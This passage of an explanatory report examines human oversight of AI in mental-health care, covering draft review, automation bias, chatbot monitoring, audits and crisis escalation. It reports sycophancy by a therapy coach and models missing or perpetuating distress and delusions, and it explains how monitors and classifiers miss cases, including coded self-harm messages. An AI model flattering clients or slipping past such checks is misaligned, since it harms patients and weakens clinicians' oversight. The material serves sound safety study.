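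Some therapists complained that reviewing drafts took too much unpaid time, but the company says clinicians are ethically and procedurally obliged to edit or discard inaccurate ones. Therapists who have this duty but no paid time for it are close to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

A summary needs a different check, because the reader has to know what it was made from. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) built TheraTrack, a dashboard that summarises a client's homework, mood ratings and journal entries and links each claim to the entry it came from. Fourteen therapists tried it on a simulated client and then gave interviews.

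Eleven clinicians strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload, but several also wanted to see the client's own words. One checked the summary against the thought records to make sure she hadn't missed anything. Another wanted to ask the software what information it had used to make a connection, so that she could disagree if her clinical reasoning led to a different conclusion.

The links also made some therapists less suspicious, because they found it hard to imagine the tool inventing anything when the raw data was one click away. But a link protects the client only if someone opens it, and therapists can't use the links to find entries the summary left out. One therapist said she had needed the full summary at first to trust the tool, but would later prefer just the highlights. She might return to the detail for a complex case, but with a routine client she would check less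 as her trust grew.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the therapists trusted their own oversight more than they trusted the model. The study can't show whether that confidence was justified, because the researchers did not plant errors in the summaries and count how many the therapists found.

### How often a human check catches an error

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained planted errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, so the check worked roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

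Human review can do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, errors were very common in those notes, and misheard words often look wrong on the page, which makes them easier to spot than errors in a fluent draft.

Clinicians are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of its size in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of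 mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the other doctors scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

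Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The average score also includes the three cases where the advice was sound, so the damage in the other three was probably greater than the average suggests.

Doctors don't always follow AI tools. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. Doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. One likely reason is that these doctors then saw the patient themselves, which gave them their own evidence. Ferris has such evidence about Colin, but a therapist covering for her during a holiday would not.

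All of these experiments involved medical doctors, and most used written cases or images. No trial of this kind has measured how often therapists catch bad drafts of messages to their own patients, so the rate for Ferris could be higher or lower than in these experiments.

### Why better drafts are harder to check

People's attention fades when they watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. Their detection rate fell by 10% to 15% in about the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

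Reading drafts is more varied than watching a dial, so a later study of visual search may be more relevant. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and need more evidence to decide they have found something.

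The number of errors that reach patients depends on three quantities. If a tool writes *N* drafts, a share *e* of them contain an error and the clinician detects a share *d* of those, then

errors reaching patients = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

If a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a month and 5% of the drafts contain errors, its therapists have 50 faulty drafts to catch. Ten faulty replies would reach patients if the therapists caught 80% of them, and 35 would if they caught 30%, which is roughly the rate for the doctors in Biro's study.

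A vendor that improves its model lowers *e*, but Wolfe's results suggest that *d* falls too. The table applies his miss rates to 1,000 drafts. Those rates come from a different task, so only the table's pattern matters.

| Drafts with an error | Share of errors missed | Errors that reach patients | If the reader still missed only 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 | 7 |
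| 1% | 30% | 3 | 0.7 |

Better drafts still reduce the number of errors reaching patients from 35 to 3, but that is about a twelvefold improvement from drafts that are fifty times more reliable. If *d* fell faster than this, the gain could disappear. For example, if the error rate halved from 4% to 2% while detection fell from 90% to 70%, the number of faulty replies reaching patients would rise from 4 to 6. It would also rise if the clinic sent many more drafts because they were better.

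Detection also varies with the kind of error. Ferris might catch nearly every wrong appointment date but miss most replies that gently reassure, so the average detection rate could be high even if most of the errors that matter to Colin are missed. Therapists also make errors in replies they write themselves, so approving AI drafts is safer for patients than writing replies unaided only if *e* × (1 − *d*) is lower than the therapist's own error rate. Studies of AI drafts seldom measure that rate.

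### How long a proper check takes

The therapists in the Danish study took a median of 18 minutes (range 15 to 25) to write a reply. At that rate, answering ten messages a day would take a therapist three hours, which makes drafts attractive.

Approving drafts doesn't save Ferris the full 18 minutes, because a careful review still requires her to read the patient's message and decide what to say. Suppose that takes her 6 minutes, and she rejects a third of the drafts and writes those replies from scratch. Her average is then 12 minutes per reply (6 + 18 ÷ 3), a saving of a third. If the review took 12 minutes and she rejected half the drafts, her average would be 21 minutes (12 + 18 ÷ 2), which is longer than working without the tool.

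The AI replies in the study had a median length of 1,674 characters, or nearly 300 words, and the patients' messages were about 100 words long, so reading both once takes close to two minutes. If a clinic's records show approvals after 40 seconds, the therapist can't have compared the draft with the message.

Results from general medicine, where messages are shorter, are not encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In actual clinical use, clinicians ignored most drafts and edited nearly all the rest. They often felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they got, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software also drafted replies to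 the many messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might cancel out.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI drafts with real exchanges between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers think that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the study's leaders. Replies in online CBT are longer and take more time to write, so AI drafting could save more time there, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

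### Making the check work better

A clinic can plant test errors among the real drafts. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert when targets later became rare, after several other methods had failed. Ferris's clinic could add one test draft a week that reassures an anxious patient, tell Ferris straight away whether she caught it, and block the software from sending it.

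Planted errors also give the clinic a rough estimate of *d*. If Ferris caught 6 out of 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%. To rely on the figure, the clinic would need to pool results from several therapists and plant the subtle errors that models really make. This method has a track record in visual search and security, but not in therapists' correspondence.

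Smaller batches are easier to arrange. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. The evidence from experts doing their actual jobs is weaker. In a British trial with about 1.2 million women, published in 2016, the second of two mammogram readers went through each batch in reverse order, so that the two would not both be tired for the same images. This did not increase the number of cancers they found. Ferris still has a good reason to approve five replies after lunch instead of twenty at six in the evening, because she would have time to open Colin's message as well as the draft.

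The easiest remedy is to write down one's own view before opening the draft. Ferris could note "don't reassure, ask him to send the file after one check". If the draft then expressed sympathy for his wish to recheck, she would see that it contradicted her note. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people recruited online, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to stop people from agreeing with an AI too easily, including one that had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but they didn't eliminate it, and people liked the most effective designs least. Participants were choosing ingredients for meals, so the results may not fully apply to therapists.

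Explanations from the AI are a less dependable safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Their effect seems to depend on the format. In a study of radiologists covered by *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The medical education review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This supports TheraTrack's links to the original entries and suggests showing Colin's message beside the draft instead of on another screen.

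If therapists still miss a particular kind of error despite these measures, the clinic should stop using AI to draft the kinds of replies where it occurs. Colin's requests for reassurance could go to Ferris with no draft attached. She would spend 18 minutes on some of them, but she would decide how to answer him without a polished draft to sway her.

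## Monitoring conversations the clinician does not approve in advance

When Colin writes to the clinic's chatbot on a Thursday evening, he wants an answer that evening, so the chatbot replies without waiting for Ferris, the clinician, to approve it. Colin has already read the reply by the time anyone checks it. The reviewer can still correct the advice, phone him or change the tool, but only if they open that conversation soon enough.

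### Reading everything in the Therabot trial

The simplest rule is that staff read every conversation. A team at Dartmouth College did this with Therabot, a chatbot that composes its own replies and was trained by the team on sample CBT dialogues. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

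After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025). Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also fell more with Therabot. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and it can't show whether the benefit came from the chatbot's CBT or from having something to write to every day. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were in no other treatment (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*), so for them Therabot was an autonomous counsellor.

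Staff stepped in 15 times over safety, for instance when someone expressed suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as ones that gave medical advice. Heinz and colleagues report that the 95% of the group who used Therabot sent 260 messages each on average, which allows a rough estimate of the rate:

- 0.95 × 106 ≈ 101 users
- 101 × 260 ≈ 26,000 messages
- 26,000 ÷ 13 = one correction per 2,000 participant messages

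This assumes that each correction was for one faulty reply, that the messages and corrections cover the same weeks, and that staff noticed every faulty reply. The last assumption is optimistic, because doctors often miss planted errors. If staff noticed only half of the faulty replies, the true rate would be one per 1,000.

The count probably leaves out milder faults too. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Dartmouth that more than 90% of an earlier version's replies were consistent with best practice, so up to one in ten were not. The trial version may have been far better, but the gap between one in ten and one in 2,000 suggests that staff corrected only serious errors. The count might not have included a reply that gently encouraged Colin to recheck his emails.

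An error that is rare per message can still be fairly common per patient. Thirteen corrections among 101 users is about one for every eight users.

Reading everything is also slow. At 15 seconds for each message and its reply, 26,000 exchanges would take about 108 hours to read, or 27 hours a week for about a hundred patients. The reader would read for about eight hours between corrections, and people's attention fades much sooner when they watch for rare events. A research team can pay for this during a trial, but few clinics could keep it up.

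Delay is the other weakness. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a chatbot study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, two members of the research team read the transcripts twice a week, so a bad reply could go unread for three or four days. They did not calculate how many cases the software's risk detection missed, although they had the transcripts.

### How Grow Therapy monitors by exception

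Scult and colleagues give the fullest published description of monitoring by exception, which they call "human-on-the-loop". They describe Grow Therapy's between-session coach, which clients used for 352,649 conversations in about ten months.

Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which allow it to help with reflection and with skills from CBT and related therapies. They forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan, guide a client through a traumatic memory or handle a crisis. If a client asks for any of these, the coach refers them to their therapist or to a crisis service. Before any client opens the app, the company tests the coach in simulated conversations, and staff and an outside security firm try to trick it into breaking its rules. In one simulated conversation, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking extra doses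 of a prescribed medicine.

While one language model composes the reply, a second checks each message from the client for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about it and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

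Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off for one client or for all of them. This is closer to the control Ferris would want than what Rejoyn gives prescribers. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* advises therapists that the coach may not suit clients with active psychosis, a severe crisis or complex trauma that needs careful pacing. But nobody at the company watches conversations live, and the alert appears in the therapist's online portal, so the therapist may not see it until they log in.

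After each conversation, another model scores it for empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They prioritize safety alerts, choose more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged conversations.

### Two faults that reviewers found

The system paused the conversations of some clients who described panic-like symptoms and showed them a crisis line. Reviewers judged this disproportionate, so the company adjusted the alert threshold. Scult and colleagues report, without giving figures, that unnecessary interruptions fell and that the system still detected genuine danger. The second claim is much harder to establish, because real emergencies are rare and a team would need many of them to notice that the system had begun to miss a few.

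The reviewers also traced the coach's tendency to side with clients in their quarrels to how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. With more history, its replies leaned further toward the client's view of the other person. Engineers reduced the amount of history, and the model's scores for avoiding sycophancy improved, though again the paper doesn't include the numbers. With less history, the coach could also lose track of something useful, such as why Colin found the last experiment hard.

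No single therapist could have made either change. Both are good evidence that clinicians' reading can improve a product, but they do not show how many faults clinicians miss.

### How many poor conversations the flags catch

Clinicians confirmed that a conversation was poor about four times as often when the software had flagged it as when it had not. This shows that the flags direct reviewers to worse conversations. Scult and colleagues take it as a sign that flags capture "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but the share captured depends on a number the paper does not report.

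Suppose the software flags 10% of conversations, and 20% of the flagged conversations are poor, compared with 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, it flags 100, of which 20 are poor. Of the 900 it does not flag, 45 are poor, so it catches 20 of the 65 poor conversations, or 31%.

The underlying rates don't matter here, provided the ratio stays at four. With 4% and 1% in place of 20% and 5%, the answer is still 31%. If the software flags a share *f* of all conversations, then

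share of poor conversations caught = 4*f* ÷ (1 + 3*f*)

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of poor conversations caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% |

So Grow Therapy could settle the question by publishing the share of conversations it flags. Even then, the result would depend on the reviewers' judgement. If they could see the software's score before they read a conversation, automation bias might have led them to agree with it, which would make the factor of four too high.

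The company doesn't publish how many conversations its clinicians read either. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026), says the clinical team reviews "a portion of all interactions". Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, says a small team may review messages "on rare occasions". Both statements could be true of a 1% sample, but they would give a therapist very different impressions. Scult and colleagues themselves advise clinicians to ask vendors how often people review conversations.

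In an April 2026 press release, Grow Therapy (2026) claimed that its safety alert system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations". The company did not say how many conversations this covered or how it looked for concerns the system had missed. If reviewers mostly read conversations the system had already flagged, they would seldom find a missed concern. The later paper does not include the 99% figure and gives no sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) for either the alerts or the quality scores.

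### How well AI models grade conversations

Monitoring by exception depends on how well one language model can judge another's work. Researchers test these graders by comparing their ratings with clinicians' ratings, and the graders do best on narrow questions about safety.

*VERA-MH* (2026), a test from the mental health company Spring Health, measures how safely a chatbot responds to a simulated user who may be suicidal. Clinicians who used its scoring guide agreed with each other at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and AI graders agreed with clinicians at least as well. The developers achieved this agreement partly by narrowing the questions.

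Grading the quality of therapy is harder. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a model scored simulated conversations on 11 CBT skills, and its scores correlated with those of expert raters at 0.56 on average. A 1986 study found a reliability of 0.59 among human raters on the same scale. *MindEval* (2025) reports that its AI grader agreed with psychologists about as closely as they agreed with one another. But where experts agree only moderately, an AI grader that does as well as an expert will still misgrade many individual conversations.

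AI graders seem less reliable when they are asked broad questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users with psychosis, cites a study that found very little agreement between AI graders and humans. It suggests that a ten-point scale and overly general criteria may have caused the disagreement. It also warns that small changes in wording can alter a grader's verdict.

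High accuracy can also hide missed cases. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* reports a test of monitoring software on 100 transcripts, which three clinicians wrote to include eight kinds of risky or inappropriate behaviour by the user or the AI. The software was over 90% accurate in every category, but its sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00. In the weakest category it missed nearly half of the cases, and its accuracy stayed high only because most transcripts did not contain that behaviour.

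Scult and colleagues include a mock conversation that shows why separate scores are useful. A client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the coach agrees at every turn and recommends keeping away from the friend. The grader rated the conversation "Good" for empathy and "Unacceptable" for sycophancy, but "Acceptable" overall, so a company that looked only at the overall rating would have passed it.

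The same grader might not catch the chatbot's reply to Colin. Advice to double-check an important payroll file is sensible for most people, so the grader would need to be told that Ferris had set Colin an experiment in not checking. One of the paper's sample replies mentions an exercise that the client's therapist has been using, so the coach can evidently receive such information, and a vendor could pass it to the grader too.

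Some automated scores could even rise when the chatbot responds badly. By the model's count, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations and expressed more motivation or readiness to act by the end of 64.9%. Colin would also sound more hopeful if the chatbot told him to go ahead and check. The paper reports no symptom scores and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the coach helps anyone get better. Ramotar and colleagues call their own similar data "early signals, not clinical proof".

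### What an audit of another chatbot found

The evidence on Grow's coach comes from the company and people who work with it. Two of the paper's authors are not employees, but one advises the company and the other collaborates with it on research. In June 2026, Grow Therapy announced a research partnership with Stanford University to develop safety standards. The partnership may eventually produce some of the missing figures.

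A more informative audit covers Ash, a mental health chatbot that Slingshot AI offers directly to the public. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for cases their software had missed and published the counts. This audit isn't independent either, because four of its six authors work for Slingshot.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot should give crisis information when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and a separate program screens the user's messages and can display a banner with the same information. The researchers had an AI grader read 20,000 real conversations four times each. Psychologists read every conversation that the grader flagged and the screening program had missed.

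| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings that had to raise a flag | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by live screening | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicide or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis information given | 3 | 0 |

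The screening program missed 80 genuine cases. It caught at most 85% of the genuine cases among the flagged conversations (456 of 536), and a smaller share if some of the 456 were false alarms. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot still gave crisis information. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the screening program missed it, but the chatbot responded with crisis information.

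Between the two months, the researchers raised the threshold for flagging a conversation because the September rule had produced more false alarms than clinicians could keep reviewing. The change looks defensible, since none of the 318 September conversations that fell below the new threshold was a failure. It also shows that staffing can determine which conversations clinicians see. A therapist who hears that "clinicians review all flagged conversations" should ask who sets the threshold and whether it changes when reviewers are busy.

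An audit of this kind can still miss whatever the AI grader misses. To check for that, psychologists read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the grader's ratings. Six involved suicide or self-harm. The grader had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis information in each. With so few cases, however, the grader's true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%.

The 600 conversations contained no failures, which limits how common failures can be. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random ones contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 600 conversations the limit is 0.5%, so the sample is compatible with up to 100 failures in the 20,000, although the audit found three. To rule out a fault as common as one in 10,000, clinicians would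 have to read about 30,000 random conversations and find no failures.

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect rare patterns. They studied only suicide and self-harm, and only users who had agreed to share data for research. Their methods don't yet apply to mania, delusions or eating disorders, let alone to an AI reply that undermines therapy homework.

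Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes independent tests of Alongside, an app whose dashboard lets school counsellors follow students' risk. The app marked a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor who relied on the dashboard might have missed a student in crisis. This is one example, and the testers don't give a failure rate. But it shows the particular danger of monitoring by exception, where a qualified, attentive person may be on duty and never see the conversation.

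### Whether clinicians could read everything after all

Scult and colleagues reject full review because it "does not work at the scale needed". That claim is less obvious when the 352,649 conversations are divided among the therapists whose clients held them than when they are counted together.

Grow's network has more than 25,000 clinicians, and over half have at least one client who uses the coach. That gives about 12,500 clinicians:

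352,649 ÷ 12,500 ÷ 10 months ≈ 2.8 conversations per clinician per month

An average therapist would have three transcripts a month to read, too few for their attention to fade. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 15 minutes.

The estimate assumes that all 12,500 clinicians had clients using the coach for the full ten months and that the conversations were evenly spread. Neither is likely. Grow Therapy introduced the coach gradually, so later months were probably busier than the average. The figure of 12,500 is half of 25,000, but the company's press release refers to half of its "active providers", who may number fewer. Some therapists recommend the coach to many clients, while others have one client who tried it once. If the clients of a tenth of the 12,500 clinicians had half of the conversations, each of those clinicians would have about 14 conversations a month to review,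 or 70 minutes of reading.

The objection applies much more strongly to approving each reply in advance, and to having a central team do all the reading. Reading the 352,649 conversations at five minutes each would take about 29,000 hours, which is full-time work for 18 people over the ten months.

A treating therapist also knows what the client is working on, which a central reviewer may not. The central team still needs to sample conversations to find faults that recur across many therapists' clients.

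Grow Therapy already makes this kind of reading fairly easy. According to its help page, therapists can use the day's appointment list to open a summary or the full messages, although clients can choose a private mode in which their therapist receives only messages that raise a safety concern. There is no report of how many therapists read either. Complaints about reviewing Talkspace's podcasts suggest that some won't unless the company pays for their time.

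Alerts add to the clinician's reading, but perhaps not by much when patients are at low risk. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot of a clinician-supervised chatbot, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none led to a phone call. The pilot excluded higher-risk people, so it offers little guidance for a clinic that treats them.

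Ferris's caseload differs greatly from the average at Grow. Her 20 patients could have 60 conversations a week with the chatbot, more than she has time to read. If she reads six at random each week, and the chatbot wrongly reassures someone in five of the 60, she has a 42% chance of seeing at least one example in the first week and an 89% chance within four weeks. Random reading is therefore a decent way to find errors the chatbot makes repeatedly.

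If Ferris read a random tenth of the conversations, she would miss a single bad reply nine times out of ten. But for some patients she can choose which conversations to read first. She knows when Colin's payroll run falls, so she can start with his conversations from that week.

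## Handing a patient at risk over to a human

Escalation means passing a patient from the AI tool to a human because the patient may be in danger or needs more than the tool is meant to give. Suppose Colin discovers that he has underpaid forty people, and at 3 a.m. on Sunday he writes to the clinic's chatbot that everyone at work would be better off without him. Escalation then takes four steps.

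1. The software notices that the message may be a sign of danger.
2. The chatbot responds, by asking Colin directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and showing him a crisis line.
3. The software alerts a person.
4. That person acts, by phoning Colin, working out how much danger he is in and getting him help.

Each step can fail while the others work. The software might classify the message as ordinary self-criticism. It might send an alert while the chatbot keeps discussing the payroll file. The chatbot might respond well and the alert might reach Ferris's inbox at 3:02, but she might not open it until 8:30 on Monday, more than 29 hours later. Or she might phone within five minutes and Colin might not pick up.

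### How well software notices danger

Openly stated suicidal thoughts are the easiest case. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a company-run test of the alert software in Sona, a mental health chatbot. After each conversation ends, the software uses a language model to review the transcript and raise an alert if needed. It flagged all 58 test conversations that clinical experts had labelled as showing active suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. The test left out ambiguous conversations, where mistakes are most likely, and the researchers could not measure how many disclosures the software missed in real use.

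The test conversations came from a version of the benchmark introduced in *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025). Besides suicidal thoughts, the benchmark covers rape, domestic violence, child abuse and sexual harassment, and it records when the events happened. The Sona study used it only for suicidal thoughts, so Ferris cannot tell from a perfect score there whether the software would notice abuse.

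Hints are harder to detect than statements, especially when scattered. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, scripted a conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The user also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, these include sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding friends. The five signs appeared either in one message or spread over 21 turns, and mental health support workers decided how strong a good response should be.

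| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The last column matters because a model can recognise distress and still respond too weakly. GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 more often failed to recognise the distress, and did not acknowledge it at all in 57% of the spread-out conversations. A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured the other Claude models, although its grades agreed closely with a researcher's blind check of 80 replies. The models ran without the instructions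 and separate safety filters that a clinic's product would normally have.

*MHDash* (2026) found that models were even weaker at judging risk when the signs emerged gradually over a conversation. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the older model GPT-4o recognized a suicidal user's danger only around the ninth or tenth turn, after the user had made it completely explicit.

Psychosis can take weeks to develop. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models one message a day for 30 days from an invented user who was isolated, short of sleep and increasingly suspicious of technology. Three models began treating the messages as a clinical problem within six days, two more did so on days 7 and 14, and six only from day 21 onward. Four never did. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled into treating them as one by day 21 but never advised the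 user to step away from the chatbot, which shows that a model can notice a problem without acting on it. The researchers ran each model only once, and the ranking is already dated because the tests took place in late 2025.

Developers report large improvements since *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found that models tended to perpetuate delusions. According to Peart and colleagues, GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% in the company's internal tests. They object that the distress in these tests is stated clearly. None of these studies gives separate results for mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. A manic patient may write cheerfully about a business plan at four in the morning, and software that checks for despair would not flag the message.

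A clinician who sees the patient every week has an advantage in noticing slow patterns. Sona's software received summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it could raise an alert only if the current one contained evidence of danger. Ferris can connect a cancelled lunch in March with a sleepless week in April. Humans miss slow patterns too. Peart and colleagues cite reviews of domestic homicides that found some police risk assessments had considered only the incident reported that day.

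### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. Suppose 50 of a service's 10,000 conversations are true emergencies. Its detector flags 90% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of the other conversations unflagged (its specificity).

- Emergencies caught: 50 × 0.90 = 45, with 5 missed
- False alarms: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199
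- Share of alerts that are real: 45 ÷ (45 + 199) ≈ 18%

The vendor can make the detector stricter or more sensitive. The first and last rows below illustrate the trade-off with invented but plausible figures.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 70% | 99.5% | 35 | 15 | 50 | 41% |
| As above | 90% | 98% | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
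| More sensitive | 98% | 90% | 49 | 1 | 995 | 5% |

The stricter setting removes about 150 false alarms but misses ten more people in danger. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while a better detector could reduce both.

This problem is hard to see in test results because test sets contain a far higher share of emergencies than ordinary use does. In Sona's test, 58 of 60 alerts (97%) were correct. With the same error rates and 50 emergencies in 10,000 conversations, only about 44% of alerts would be correct. If specificity were 97.7%, the bottom of the study's 95% confidence interval, the share would fall to 18%. In the audit of the chatbot Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, the AI grader flagged 11 of the 600 random conversations, and 6 of those flags (about 55%) were correct, despite a specificity of 99.2%.

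The share of alerts that are real also depends on the definition of "real". Sona's clinicians completed 71 assessments of people who had triggered alerts, using a short set of questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. In 30 the person answered no to every question, in 40 they reported some risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and in 1 they were currently thinking of suicide. So 58% of these alerts were real if any reported risk counts, but only 1% were if the person must be having suicidal thoughts when assessed. *Between Help and Harm* notes that researchers have no unified classification of mental health crises, which makes vendors' accuracy figures hard to compare.

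### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can cut off a patient's conversation, prompt a call from a stranger, or worry a relative who did not know about the therapy. At worst, it can bring police to the patient's door. Ferris's 20 patients have about 60 conversations a week, so the 98% detector would give her roughly one false alarm a week. That is little work, but with four or five false alarms for every real one, she might well put off opening the next alert.

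The VERA-MH safety test rates flagging risk where there is none as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm, and failing to recognise risk as having high potential for harm (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). That is sensible for a single conversation, but a false alarm can also cause a detector to miss risk later. If Colin got a call from a crisis worker after joking that month-end would kill him, he might keep quiet when he really was in danger, and a detector's measured sensitivity doesn't account for what patients withhold. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have underreported suicidal thoughts or avoided clinicians' calls because they knew their answers could prompt a call.

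A chatbot can reduce false alarms by asking patients directly whether they are in danger before anyone phones. Colin could then explain the joke in a few seconds. But patients in danger sometimes deny it, so a "no" should lower the urgency of an alert without deleting it. VERA-MH scores asking about the risk separately from noticing it.

### Crisis lines, treating clinicians and on-call teams

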